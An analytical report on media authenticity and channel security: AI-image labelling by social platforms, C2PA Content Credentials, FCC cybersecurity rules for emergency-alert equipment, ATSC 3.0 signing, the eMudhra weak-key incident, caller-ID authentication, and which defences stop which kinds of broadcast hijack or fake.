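LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but for different reasons. LinkedIn caught everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, while Pinterest caught OpenAI and Meta but missed Google. Either pattern gives two-thirds if Indicator used about as many files from each company. Google and OpenAI write their credentials to different versions of the standard, and Pinterest's software could interpret only one of them. IPTC suggests that every generator write both a credential and the plain tag, so that a platform that reads either can identify the file as AI-generated. This would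 take little effort.

The companies describe their own systems more favourably. According to IPTC's July guide, TikTok automatically labels uploads whose credentials record the use of AI, but it labelled only about a third of the test files. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Mantzarlis thinks platforms accept a low detection rate for other companies' AI content and leave disclosure to the people who post it.

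Indicator tested fresh files straight from three of the largest AI companies, which should be easy to label. The audits also covered only AI labels. There is less to report on whether platforms tell viewers that a photograph came from a camera. YouTube has a "created with a camera" notice that relies on credentials, and LinkedIn's pin appears on signed photographs as well as AI images. Web browsers don't show credentials by default, so readers have to install an extension to see them on a news site.

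### Do people notice, and does it change their minds?

The evidence is weakest on the last step, how viewers respond to a label. In its deployment guidance, C2PA tells publishers to explain the icon in plain language because most people will not be familiar with it. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people that it was fake. IPTC cites a Media Futures study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. According to its title, C2PA labels increase trust in digital news platforms. Neither the Post nor IPTC gives an effect size or mentions any effect on sharing.

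Viewers who recognise an AI image as AI are judging it more accurately, but those who trust a news site more because it displays provenance labels may not be, since a validly signed photograph can still have a false caption.

Another problem with these experiments is that researchers usually show the label to every participant in the treated group and ask about it soon afterwards, whereas a person scrolling through a feed may never look at the corner of the picture. Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake by 10 percentage points among people who read it, and one viewer in five reads it. The label then lowers belief by an average of 2 points across the whole audience. To measure the real effect, a platform would have to show the label to a random half of its users and compare what the two groups share. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* still lists the display of provenance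 information as a direction for research.

Patchy labelling may also do some harm. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned that it could have unexpected consequences for trust online, and a simple calculation gives him some support. If half the images in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 46% of those, the average of the five rates in the March audit, then 35% of the unlabelled images are still AI-made. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, the figure is 46%, so the lack of a label there is almost no evidence that a photograph is real.

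Viewers who don't trust the labels can try to check for themselves, but this isn't easy either. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

### Multiplying the steps

The table follows two images, a news photograph and an AI-generated picture, through the whole chain. Only two of the eight rates are measurements, and the other six are guesses that readers can replace.

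| Step | News photograph | AI picture |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | 0.22% (IPTC's crawl) | 60% (assumed) |
| Survives until the platform reads it | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Displayed | 33% (assumed) | 46% (average in Indicator's March 2026 audit) |
| Noticed and understood | 30% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) |
| **Reach** | **0.011%** | **4.1%** |

For the AI picture, "attached" covers IPTC's plain tag as well as a signed credential, because the audit counted labels from either.

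On these numbers, a credential informs the viewer in about one in 9,000 viewings of a news photograph and about one in 24 viewings of an AI picture. The AI picture's figure is low because the rates for each step multiply, although none of them is very low. Four steps that each work half the time give a reach of 6%, and four steps at 80% give 41%.

The photograph's reach is limited almost entirely by the first row, the share of photographs that carry credentials. Even if platforms and viewers did their parts perfectly, its reach could not exceed 0.22%. If half of all news photographs carried credentials and nothing else improved, it would rise to 2.5%. No single row limits the AI picture's reach in this way, and an error in any of the guesses would change its reach proportionally. If 10% of viewers notice the label instead of 30%, its reach falls to 1.4%.

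The real figures are lower than these for two reasons. First, the 46% average gives LinkedIn and Pinterest the same weight as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where far more people look at pictures and videos and the rates were lower. Second, the table covers people who aren't trying to hide anything. Someone passing off an AI-generated flood as real can crop the file or take a screenshot first, which reduces the second rate to roughly zero.

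### Members, files and the dispute over the rollout

Supporters of the standard tend to cite how many organisations back it. These are the figures in circulation, with what each one counts:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 400 | Organisations in C2PA beyond its steering committee, July 2026 |
| More than 6,000 | Members and affiliates of the wider movement, according to Microsoft |
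| 54 | Products that had passed C2PA's conformance programme by May 2026 |
| More than 3 billion | Videos TikTok says it has labelled as AI-generated, by any method |
| 15 of 6,845 | Images on mostly news sites that contained a credential, July 2026 |

Only the last of these is a rate for credentials on files. TikTok's total, reported in Make Influence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, also counts invisible watermarks and labels that users added themselves, and it has no denominator. Membership is a weak guide to practice, since anyone may use the standard without joining, and Meta helps to run C2PA although its generator does not attach credentials to what it makes. C2PA (2026) marked its fifth anniversary by announcing that thousands of organisations "implement and contribute to" the standard, but this count does not separate a camera maker that signs every photograph from a company that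 has only joined a mailing list.

Optimists can point to more than membership. A major phone maker now signs ordinary photographs, TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and four of the five platforms improved in the five months between Indicator's audits. Legislators in California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam have adopted or prepared labelling rules, which should push platforms to keep their voluntary promises. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, thinks the platforms already have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. The audit results fit his view quite well, because the failures had mundane causes, such as one company's software not reading another's format.

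According to the marketing company Make Influence, the think tank RAND published an analysis in June 2026 called *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. It reportedly argues that C2PA works only if every step from capture to display follows the standard, and that this is unrealistic when most platforms recompress uploads. The argument is right about the signed record, which all the platforms in the Post's test destroyed. It is less persuasive about labels, because a platform can read the credential before it recompresses the file, as LinkedIn does.

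PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) blamed slow adoption on the order of the rollout. The photography site spent two weeks using a browser extension that displays credentials and found it mostly useless, because almost no photographs online had any. Camera makers told the site that they were waiting for publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for cameras. PetaPixel also called Samsung's approach of signing only AI images backward. It argued that C2PA should prove that photographs are real, because people would then distrust pictures without credentials and nobody would need to prove that an image is AI-made. The software engineer Goedecke agrees on his blog that signing AI images alone is pointless. He thinks the standard is a good idea but will take many years to cover all images, with a lot of "safety theater" in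 the meantime.

Many people post AI pictures with no intention of deceiving anyone, and a label on those pictures helps whoever sees them next, so "pointless" goes too far. But PetaPixel and Goedecke are right that AI labels alone can't make a missing credential a reason to doubt a picture. That would require credentials on most genuine photographs, which depends largely on phone makers. Apple's choice of a separate, opt-in system on its two most expensive models makes that look further off.

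One narrower use of credentials doesn't depend on widespread adoption. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells image authentication and sits on C2PA's steering committee, concedes that authenticity will take time to become ubiquitous. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) argues that organisations should require verified images wherever AI helps to decide something important, such as an insurance claim after a car accident. His company would profit from such a rule, but an insurer could apply it without relying on social networks to keep the credential or on the public to notice a Content Credentials pin. The insurer can tell customers which app to photograph the damage with, receive the original file directly, check it and refuse anything that fails.

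## How are the channels themselves secured?

Each kind of channel has its own way of establishing who is sending, and a machine the audience never sees usually does the checking. An insurer can refuse a photograph that fails its checks, but someone listening to the radio during a flood has no similar way to screen a broadcast and depends on the station to keep intruders out of its equipment.

| Channel | What identifies the sender | Who checks | Main gap |
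|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and older television | A login to the station's equipment | The equipment | Receivers cannot check the programme |
| US emergency alerts sent over the internet | The federal alert system's signature | The station's alert unit | The unit may accept an alert with no signature |
| ATSC 3.0 television | A signature on the data that describes the channels | The television set | Most sets in use receive only the older standard |
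| Websites and streams | A certificate for the site's name | The browser or app | Any trusted authority can vouch for any site |
| Phone calls | A signature from the caller's phone company | The recipient's phone company | Many calls lose the signature on the way |
| Signed live video | A signature on each segment | The video player | Hardly anyone uses it yet |

### The FCC's rules for broadcast equipment

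The FCC adopted its order in June 2026, after intruders repeatedly hijacked stations through internet audio boxes and alert units. The rules took effect on 29 September (Federal Register, 2026). They apply to everyone who must relay emergency alerts, including radio and television stations and cable and satellite operators.

NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, wanted the order to cover only alert units. The FCC rejected this and included studio-transmitter links and other remotely managed equipment that feeds the programme, because an intruder would have much the same opportunity to air a false alert through them.

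Operators must replace factory passwords before using the equipment on air. The new passwords must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not be used anywhere else. One-time codes, cryptographic keys and similar methods are acceptable alternatives. Operators must also install the manufacturer's security updates promptly, though they may test them first, and put the equipment behind a firewall or on a separate network so that only authorised people and devices can manage it remotely. *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (Hormell, 2026) reports that the FCC published answers to common questions shortly before the deadline, narrowing which equipment the password rule covers.

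The evidence for the firewall rule came from REC Networks, which represents small radio stations. It found 730 servers on the open internet that showed the login page of one make of alert unit, 288 of them on the port normally used for unencrypted web pages. For the update rule, the FCC relied on its October 2023 nationwide alert test, in which about 23% of alert units had outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates. The next nationwide test, which could provide a comparison, was due in November 2026 (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*).

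Stations largely police themselves. They don't have to certify that they comply, and the FCC considers it impractical to assess the equipment of thousands of operators. The radio engineer Aaron Read told the FCC that some station owners don't know about the risks, while others don't care and are betting that the FCC will never enforce the rules. That bet will still look reasonable unless the FCC penalises stations that ignore the order.

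The FCC also put the main responsibility on stations rather than manufacturers, because it attributed the break-ins mainly to weak passwords, missing updates and exposed devices, not to faulty design. But shipping every unit with the same password is a design choice, which manufacturers can avoid by printing a different password on each box. Britain already bans the practice for consumer devices that connect to the internet.

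### What the rules cost, and what the FCC dropped

The FCC estimates that the rules will cost at most $26 million a year. It assumes that 25,800 operators each need ten hours of a manager's time, at $65 an hour plus 7% for wage growth and 46% for benefits. That is about $1,015 per operator.

It calculates how little harm the rules would need to prevent to pay for themselves, which is 0.00009% of a year's US economic output, but doesn't estimate the benefits in dollars. This is a weak test, because $26 million is a tiny share of the economy whatever it buys. The cost per attack prevented is more informative. If the rules stopped 20 hijacks a year, each would have to cause $1.3 million of harm for the rules to break even. An hour of offensive audio on a sports station probably doesn't cause that much, but a convincing false evacuation order in a large city could cause far more. The economic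 case therefore depends on preventing rare, serious attacks.

In 2022 the FCC had proposed a much broader scheme. Operators would have had to write a cybersecurity plan, certify every year that they had one, and report break-ins to the FCC. The plans would have covered the three current duties, as well as extra login checks, replacement of unsupported equipment and safe disposal of old devices.

The FCC estimated that the plans would cost $21 million a year, less than its estimate for the narrower rules, because it had counted only the time needed to write, update and certify the plans. It now accepts that it left out the cost of carrying them out. National Public Radio said the estimate was too low by a factor of ten or more, and the National Television Association estimated that a first assessment would cost $10,000 and a yearly review about $2,000. Operators also feared being penalised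 simply for being attacked. The FCC concluded that fixing the weaknesses intruders kept exploiting was better value than requiring the plans.

Dropping the broader plan left some gaps. A station may still use an alert unit that no longer receives updates. The FCC also postponed requiring operators to report break-ins, because CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is writing its own reporting rules. For now, an operator that discovers an intruder before a false alert goes out does not have to tell the FCC, which makes it harder to know whether the new rules are working.

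### Checking who sent an alert

A station's alert unit can receive an alert either over the internet from IPAWS, the federal system that more than 2,000 authorities use to send warnings, or by listening to another station's broadcast. The station relays any alert it hears this way, and other stations may be listening to it in turn. The FCC calls this a "daisy chain". An intruder who puts a false alert on one station can therefore sometimes get it onto others.

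IPAWS signs every alert it sends over the internet, and alert units must reject an alert with an invalid signature. But the current rules let them air unsigned alerts, so a forger can get past the check by leaving the signature out. The FCC has proposed that units reject unsigned internet alerts too. Reply comments on the proposal were due on 29 September, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026).

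The main danger is that units might reject genuine warnings, but in the 2023 test only 23 of 20,682 participants reported problems with the signature. It is less certain how many state and local systems outside IPAWS can sign their alerts. In 2018 the FCC declined to require signatures because many authorities were not yet using them.

Alerts relayed over the air are much harder to sign, because the station sends the alert's data as audible tones, which carry very little information per second. An FCC advisory council calculated that adding a signature made with a 2,048-bit key, and sending it twice, would take 8.6 seconds. If each station in the chain had to do this, three relays would delay an urgent alert, such as a tornado warning, by about 26 seconds.

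Common elliptic-curve signatures would take about two seconds to send at the same rate, because they are 512 bits long, a quarter of the length. But the FCC also asks whether the system should resist future quantum computers, and signatures designed to do so are much longer. The shortest version of ML-DSA, the main US standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, which would take about 80 seconds to send twice.

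Signing the tones would create other problems. Alert units would have to download up-to-date certificates for every station they listen to, and the internet may be down in a disaster. Home weather radios respond to the same tones and might not be able to handle the extra data. A signature on the tones might also leave the spoken message unprotected, so an attacker could combine a genuine header with a false recording. The FCC has asked for comments on these problems but has not proposed a rule. It is keeping the daisy chain because it works when the internet and mobile networks fail.

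The June order does not cover Wireless Emergency Alerts, which phone companies send to mobile phones. Attackers could use fake base stations to send false alerts, according to a 2016 advisory report, but the FCC knows of no successful attack.

### Television that signs its signal

ATSC 3.0, the newer American television standard, lets a television authenticate the broadcasts it receives. Along with the pictures and sound, a station transmits tables that list the available channels, the locations of their streams and the interactive apps to load. The standard's security rules let the station sign these tables and apps. The television checks the signature and the station's certificate, much as a browser checks a website. The station can also broadcast the certificate and a recent report on the certificate's status, so a television can check them without an internet connection.

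An intruder with a strong transmitter, like the one in Chicago in 1987, could not sign tables in the station's name. But the television must refuse unsigned tables, or an intruder could leave out the signature, as with the internet alerts. The signature covers the tables and apps, but not every second of picture and sound. If an intruder replaced the programme in the studio, before it reached the signing equipment, the station would broadcast the replacement under valid tables.

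By 2025 stations had launched ATSC 3.0 in markets covering about three-quarters of American households. It protects far fewer homes, because most sets receive only the older ATSC 1.0 standard, which has no such signature. It is unclear how many stations sign their tables. Some also encrypt their ATSC 3.0 programmes, but, like HBO's scrambling in 1986, this restricts who can watch and does not stop an intruder from transmitting.

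### How a browser recognises a website

When a newspaper applies for a certificate for its website, the certificate authority usually checks only that the applicant controls the site's domain name. It may ask the newspaper to place a particular file on the site or add an entry to the domain's DNS records.

Authorities keep their most important key, the root key, offline. They use it to certify intermediate keys, and they sign nearly all of these certificates with those. A browser that trusts the root will accept any certificate that leads back to it. Because most authorities may issue certificates for any site, the newspaper's readers depend on dozens of authorities that the newspaper has never dealt with.

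### Eight weak keys

On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne sent the browser makers proof that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were no longer secret. Wayne had used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Anyone with one of the keys could create a certificate for any website. If they also intercepted a reader's connection, for example by running the Wi-Fi network in a café, they could serve an altered news page that appeared to come from the real site.

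The eMudhra keys were easy to guess. A private key of this type should be a random 384-bit number *d*. The public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve. For a properly chosen *d*, the best known methods of finding *d* from *Q* take about 2¹⁹² steps, far beyond any computer. But one of eMudhra's keys was the number 4, and others were 56 and 115, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). A program that computed 1*G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on, comparing each result with *Q*, would find the key 4 on its fourth attempt.

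Greig reports that eMudhra blamed a flaw in one step of the procedure it used to create the keys in April 2025. Two independent audits missed the problem, which lasted 18 months. Certificates contain the public key, so anyone who tried small numbers could have recovered the private keys during that time without contacting eMudhra. The company said no compromises or data breaches had resulted. This is somewhat reassuring, but eMudhra would not necessarily know if someone had used a forged certificate against readers on one network.

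Mozilla, which makes Firefox, received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates at 22:59, according to Jackson's message to Mozilla's security mailing list, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Mozilla added them to a blocklist that Firefox downloads automatically, so users didn't have to update or restart the browser. Chrome also blocked the certificates on 17 October, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to Jackson's public guide to the incident, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). eMudhra said it had revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery.

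Much other software doesn't check for revocation and needed an update. When Jackson compiled the guide, fixes were available for Ubuntu and the Go programming language but still pending for Node.js, which many servers run. On Macs, the operating system blocked the certificates, but the built-in command-line tool curl still accepted them because it used a separate file that Apple had not updated.

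The certificates were not due to expire until April 2040. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that exposure would last longest in older software releases, forgotten systems and embedded devices that carry their own certificate lists. In media, these could include televisions, streaming boxes and the audio equipment at remote transmitters, which owners seldom update.

Blocking an authority also hurts its honest customers. Mozilla's *eMudhra* case file, still open on 10 November, lists reports that two Indian government websites would not load. eMudhra announced that it was leaving the global market for website certificates, which had brought in 1% of its revenue. India's technology ministry defended the company and accused some social media accounts of fear-mongering.

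Revocation worked much better here than for Nikon's cameras. A few companies control most browsers and can send out a list of blocked certificates within hours, whereas Content Credentials depend on many separate validators.

### When the server itself is the problem

In the same week, website operators had to deal with PHP2Shell, a critical flaw in the programming language PHP. By one estimate, about 70% of websites run on some form of PHP. In *How to Protect Your Station From PHP2Shell*, Langan (2026) told broadcasters that administrators had taken sites offline to protect them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he had not seen anything like it "in a long, long time".

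A secure connection doesn't protect against a flaw like this, because it delivers whatever is on the server, including an altered flood clip. An intruder with enough control could also copy the server's private key and impersonate the site from another server until the certificate expired or the newspaper had it revoked.

Signing the clip beforehand, with a key kept elsewhere, would expose the change, but this is awkward for a publisher whose website automatically resizes and re-signs each picture. If the resizing software can also sign pictures, an intruder who takes it over may be able to sign a fake. Keeping the key in separate hardware stops the intruder from stealing it, but not from using the hardware to sign a fake.

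The flaw also matters to stations' broadcast equipment. Jeff Geerling, a software engineer, told Langan that millions of routers and embedded tools use PHP, although many are not exposed to the internet. The FCC's rule on prompt updates had been in force for about three weeks when news of the flaw broke. The rule could help only if manufacturers issued fixes and station engineers knew which of their devices contained PHP.

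### Who is calling?

For most of the telephone's history, a caller's equipment could make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. American phone companies now use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to check the number. The largest companies had to adopt it on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 2021.

When a customer makes a call, the phone company creates a record containing the caller's number, the number dialled, the time and a rating called an attestation. The company signs the record and sends it with the call, along with a link to its certificate. The recipient's company fetches the certificate, checks the signature, and compares the numbers and the time with those of the incoming call. The time check makes it hard to reuse an old record for a new call. The recipient's company may then show a tick on the recipient's phone, label the call as likely spam or block it.

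| Attestation | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B, partial | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number |
| C, gateway | It knows only where the call entered its network, often from abroad |

The signature reliably identifies the phone company, but the accuracy of the attestation depends on how well that company knows its customers. Lingo Telecom gave an A rating to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire in January 2024, although the number on the screen belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who had nothing to do with them. The FCC later penalised the company. An A rating also does not show who is speaking, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately and uses a cloned voice still qualifies for one.

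Coverage is incomplete because the signature travels with the call only over internet-based connections. If any company along the route uses older equipment, the signature is usually lost, so recipients can currently infer little from its absence. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that fewer than half of calls still had a signature on arrival in 2024. Its figures come from phone companies that use its software, so they may not represent every network. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies to authenticate calls on older networks too.

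### Signing a live stream piece by piece

Software can sign an ordinary Content Credential only for a finished file, but viewers watch a live broadcast before it is finished. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard therefore protects the stream in pieces.

Streaming services already divide video into segments a few seconds long. The broadcaster's encoder hashes each segment, numbers it and signs the result, so the player can check a segment before showing it. A changed segment no longer matches its hash, and the player can detect removed or reordered segments from the numbers.

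To attach the signatures, the encoder can put a full manifest in every segment and link each manifest to the previous one. Or it can send one manifest at the start that introduces a temporary signing key, then attach a much smaller record, signed with that key, to each segment. The second method saves data on slow connections. If a manifest takes 10 kilobytes and each segment lasts four seconds, a full manifest in every segment would add 0.4% to a stream of 5 megabits a second, but nearly 7% to a mobile stream of 300 kilobits a second.

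Signing each segment of a stream combines the two kinds of defence. The signatures stay with the content, but they also provide much of what channel integrity requires, because a player set to accept a particular broadcaster's signatures can check that each segment comes from that broadcaster and follows the previous one. If an intruder replaced the stream on a delivery network's servers, the player would detect the change at the first replaced segment. It could warn the viewer or stop, but it could not recover the missing programme.

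Many services insert different adverts for different viewers, so a player needs some way to tell a legitimate advert from a hijack. Services also convert a stream into several quality levels, each of which needs its own signatures, so the broadcaster must either sign them all or trust another company to do so. If an intruder gets into the studio and inserts material before the encoder, that material still gets a valid signature.

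C2PA presents signed live video as a tool for broadcasting as well as streaming. But as of July 2026 it had no known use outside trials, so there is no public record of how well it works in a regular service.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and dishonest owners

Every method described here authenticates a key, a login, a phone number or a site name, so an impostor who gains control of one can still pass as its owner. In January 2024 someone took over the phone number linked to the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, used it to reset the account's password, and falsely announced that the regulator had approved a new kind of bitcoin fund. The price of bitcoin jumped before the agency corrected the post. Readers were on the real X website, looking at the regulator's real account, so neither the certificate nor the account name showed that anything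 was wrong.

A deceiver can also register a misleading name and secure it properly. In 2022 the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copied the websites of newspapers including *The Guardian* and *Der Spiegel* at addresses resembling the originals. The owner of a lookalike address can get a valid certificate for it, because the certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the address, not that the applicant is the newspaper it resembles.

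Insiders can pass every check without stealing anything. John MacDougall, who overrode HBO's satellite signal in 1986, had permission to use the uplink equipment, though not for that purpose. Requiring two people to approve each change would make such misuse harder, but a live newsroom can't wait for a second person to approve every sentence.

Better channel security doesn't protect an audience from deception by the channel's rightful owner. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's state-controlled Channel One, walked onto the set of the main evening news and held up a poster telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. She was on screen for a few seconds before the channel cut to other footage. Judged only by channel integrity, her protest was a breach and the rest of the bulletin was authentic.

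## Which defence would have stopped which attack?

Whether a defence works depends on how a deception reaches people. The table below assumes that each defence is in place on the attacker's route and works as designed. "Stops" means the deception doesn't get through. "Helps" means the defence catches some versions of the attack, or leaves evidence that a viewer, platform or investigator can use. Channel security means whatever protects the attacker's route, such as a station's passwords and firewalls, an account's login checks, or the signatures on phone calls.

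| Attack | Watermark | Content Credentials | Channel security | Signed live video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack with real footage | Does nothing | Helps | Stops | Helps |
| Hijack with AI content | Helps | Helps | Stops | Helps |
| Fake from an ordinary account | Helps | Helps | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Fake from a stolen official account | Helps | Helps | Stops | Does nothing |
| Faked phone call | Helps | Does nothing | Helps | Does nothing |
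| Owner publishes altered media | Helps | Helps | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Only channel security stops attacks outright, because it keeps intruders out whether or not the audience checks. Watermarks and credentials only leave evidence that somebody has to look for and act on. A platform could stop more fakes by refusing every file with an AI watermark, but it would also block many harmless pictures.

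### The doubtful cells

Content Credentials help against a hijack only if the outlet publishes files. If an intruder swaps the flood clip on a newspaper's website, the replacement lacks the newspaper's signature, and a reader whose browser shows credentials might notice. An FM broadcast has no file to carry a credential, so the entry for radio should be "does nothing". Hijackers can also air real footage with valid credentials, as they would have in January 2026 if the protest videos they showed on Iranian television had carried their cameras' signatures.

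Signed live video doesn't help against an intruder in the studio. Even when the check blocks a fake broadcast, viewers see only a blank screen. During a flood, that is better than a false evacuation order, but viewers still miss the real news.

Securing the channel does not completely stop account theft. The thief who took over the SEC's X account in 2024 needed only control of its phone number, because the regulator had asked X to switch off the second login step some months earlier. A login that required a physical key would have kept the thief out, but not a disgruntled employee who held the key. As a fallback, an organisation can attach credentials to its pictures, signed with a key kept away from the account, so that a thief could post but not sign. This only protects followers who know that the organisation signs all its pictures.

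Phone calls are the hardest case for all four defences. Call authentication checks the number, not the voice. A voice generator's watermark might survive the narrow, compressed audio of a phone line, but the phone company would have to run a detector on private conversations to warn the person answering. The watermark is more likely to help an investigator who has a recording and wants to know which generator produced it.

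### Testing the table on two hijacks

The December 2023 hijack in the United Arab Emirates combined a break-in with an AI newsreader. Channel security should therefore have stopped it, but that security depended on an unofficial streaming supplier that had little reason to care about it. According to Adweek, the hackers published videos of themselves breaking into three online streaming services.

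The viewer's set-top box could have caught the swap by checking the original broadcaster's signature on each video segment, but C2PA's standard did not cover live video until January 2026. A supplier that resends channels without permission is also unlikely to preserve their signatures or sell a box that requires them. An encrypted connection to the supplier would not have caught the swap, since the false bulletin presumably came from the supplier's own servers. A watermark would have helped only if the newsreader came from a generator that added one and the box ran a detector. No account of the attack mentions the box making any checks.

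At KFNC in Houston, the intruder aired a recorded song and a synthesized voice that imitated nobody, so the hijack belongs in the first row. No listener's radio could have detected the hijack. Stations already send song titles alongside the sound at about 1,200 bits a second, so they could send a 512-bit signature in less than a second. But each radio receives the sound with slightly different noise, so a plain hash of it would never match the signed one, and existing radios would not check the signature.

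The check was needed one step earlier, at the Barix box feeding the transmitter, which should have accepted instructions and audio only from the station. Rietschel of Barix told Radio World that such hacks would continue unless stations put these links on a VPN, an encrypted network that only authorised machines can join, or at least kept the boxes' settings pages off the internet. By securing this one box, KFNC would have protected every listener. Signing the audio stream would have been a weaker defence, because an intruder who can change the box's settings can probably turn off the signature check too.

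NewscastStudio's *Small broadcasters warn FCC that ATSC 3.0 costs threaten free TV access* (2025) reports that newer American televisions, built for ATSC 3.0, are designed to treat a transmitter without a certificate as untrusted and show an error message or nothing at all. The standard's security rules, which ATSC (2026) updated in April, also cover revoked certificates. But in tests described in NewscastStudio's *Weigel Broadcasting challenges ATSC 3.0 Security Authority’s control over NextGen TV* (2025), one make of converter box displayed a message telling viewers to restart it, while LG televisions and some other boxes, which could not yet simulate full enforcement, kept showing the signal.

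Strict enforcement could also cut viewers off from legitimate stations. A small station that let its certificate lapse would look to its viewers much like a hijacker, and they might lose the channel during a flood.

*ATSC 3 Update* (2025), from the technology blog Lon.TV, argues that signing solves a problem that hardly exists. It calls the 1987 Max Headroom intrusion in Chicago the only real hijack and blames later incidents on default passwords and mistakes inside stations. This omits the intruders who overpowered Southern Television's relay and HBO's satellite. But it is right about passwords, and signing would not have helped an ATSC 3.0 station hijacked the way KFNC was.

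### When the official account posts the altered picture

On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong looked composed in the photograph, but about half an hour later the White House's X account posted a version in which she was weeping. According to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), the account did not disclose the alteration, and the deputy communications director later acknowledged it indirectly.

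Channel security could not have helped here, because nobody had stolen the account or tampered with X. The picture was believable largely because the account was official.

The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) first reported that SynthID, Google's watermarking tool, had identified the picture as altered with Google's AI tools. When its reporters repeated the test at Google's request, they got inconsistent results, including one that classified the altered picture as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy but didn't explain it, and The Intercept revised its article and headline. Someone certainly altered the photograph, and they probably used Google's AI, though its use is unconfirmed.

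Older kinds of evidence settled the matter. Readers could compare the picture with Noem's, and Levy Armstrong's attorney, who was present at the arrest, said she hadn't been crying. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest. Jia and colleagues advise matching the response to the strength of the evidence, since a detector's score can justify a closer look but still be far too weak for a public accusation. The Intercept's experience supports this advice.

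The "helps" rating for Content Credentials in this row applies only when someone other than the deceiver signed an earlier version. An owner who wants to mislead can delete the editing record or omit the use of AI from it. A signed original would have proved which picture came first, but in this case anyone could see that without a signature. A signed original would have mattered more if the White House had held the only photograph.

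### Recovering from a leaked key

Every one of these defences relies on a secret, and secrets leak. What happens next differs a good deal.

| What leaks | The remedy | Who has to act | What happens to older material |
|---|---|---|---|
| A station's password | Change it | The station | Nothing |
| A website authority's key | Block the authority's certificates and issue new ones to its customers | Browser makers, then all other software | Nothing, since browsers check a page only on delivery |
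| A camera's or newsroom's signing key | Revoke the certificate | Every validator | Signatures without a trusted timestamp become doubtful |
| The secret behind a watermark | Switch to a new mark | The AI developer | Every file with the old mark becomes doubtful |

The eMudhra case is close to the best revocation can do. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) dates the first report to 18:05 UTC on 17 October, and Chrome blocked the keys less than two hours later, according to Keyfactor's *eMudhra CA Key Compromise* (2026). Chrome blocked the keys themselves, not just the eight certificates. Another authority, Sectigo, had also vouched for some of eMudhra's keys, so a browser that blocked only eMudhra's own certificates might still have accepted a forgery through Sectigo's.

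The case was still messy. Two of the eight certificates were for signing software, not for securing websites. The maintainers of certifi, a list of trusted authorities that many Python programs use, removed eMudhra's root certificates and later narrowed the removal.

Nikon faced a similar task in September 2025, although its keys had not leaked and the fault lay in what its camera would sign. Suspending the service only stopped new cameras from getting certificates. As PetaPixel explains, a camera that already had a certificate could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which a forger would not do. Revoking the certificates also had little effect, because the available checking tools did not check for revocation by default. When someone changed that setting, the false pictures failed the check. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could.

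The difference comes mostly from what the checking software does by default. Jackson told other software makers that a program needed no repair if it reliably checked for revocation and refused the connection when it got no answer. C2PA can't copy this rule unchanged, because a validator that refused every photograph without a revocation answer would reject many of those taken in places with no signal.

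A failure of the signing system also does more lasting damage to photographs than to websites, and better software would not change that. If a website's certificate authority fails, the site can get a new certificate from another authority the same day, and nobody needs to verify yesterday's page. A photograph of last year's flood may still need to be verified, and the photographer can't retake it. Trusted timestamps can keep pictures signed before the theft of a signing key verifiable, provided investigators can date the theft.

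Watermarks are in the weakest position because nobody can revoke a mark inside files that people have already copied. If the software that writes SynthID's mark leaked, forgers could add it to any genuine photograph. Google could change the mark on new images, but the 180 billion images and videos it has already marked would be hard to tell from forgeries, except where it had kept their fingerprints.

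### Reach, cost and the share of harm by route

A station can protect itself, and its listeners lose little if neighbouring stations do nothing, although a false alert on one station can set off others that relay it. The FCC estimates that the new rules cost each operator about $1,015 a year, or about two cents per listener for a station with 50,000 listeners. An ATSC 3.0 certificate costs each station another $998 a year. NewscastStudio notes that broadcasters have only one practical certificate supplier, whereas websites can choose from more than 100.

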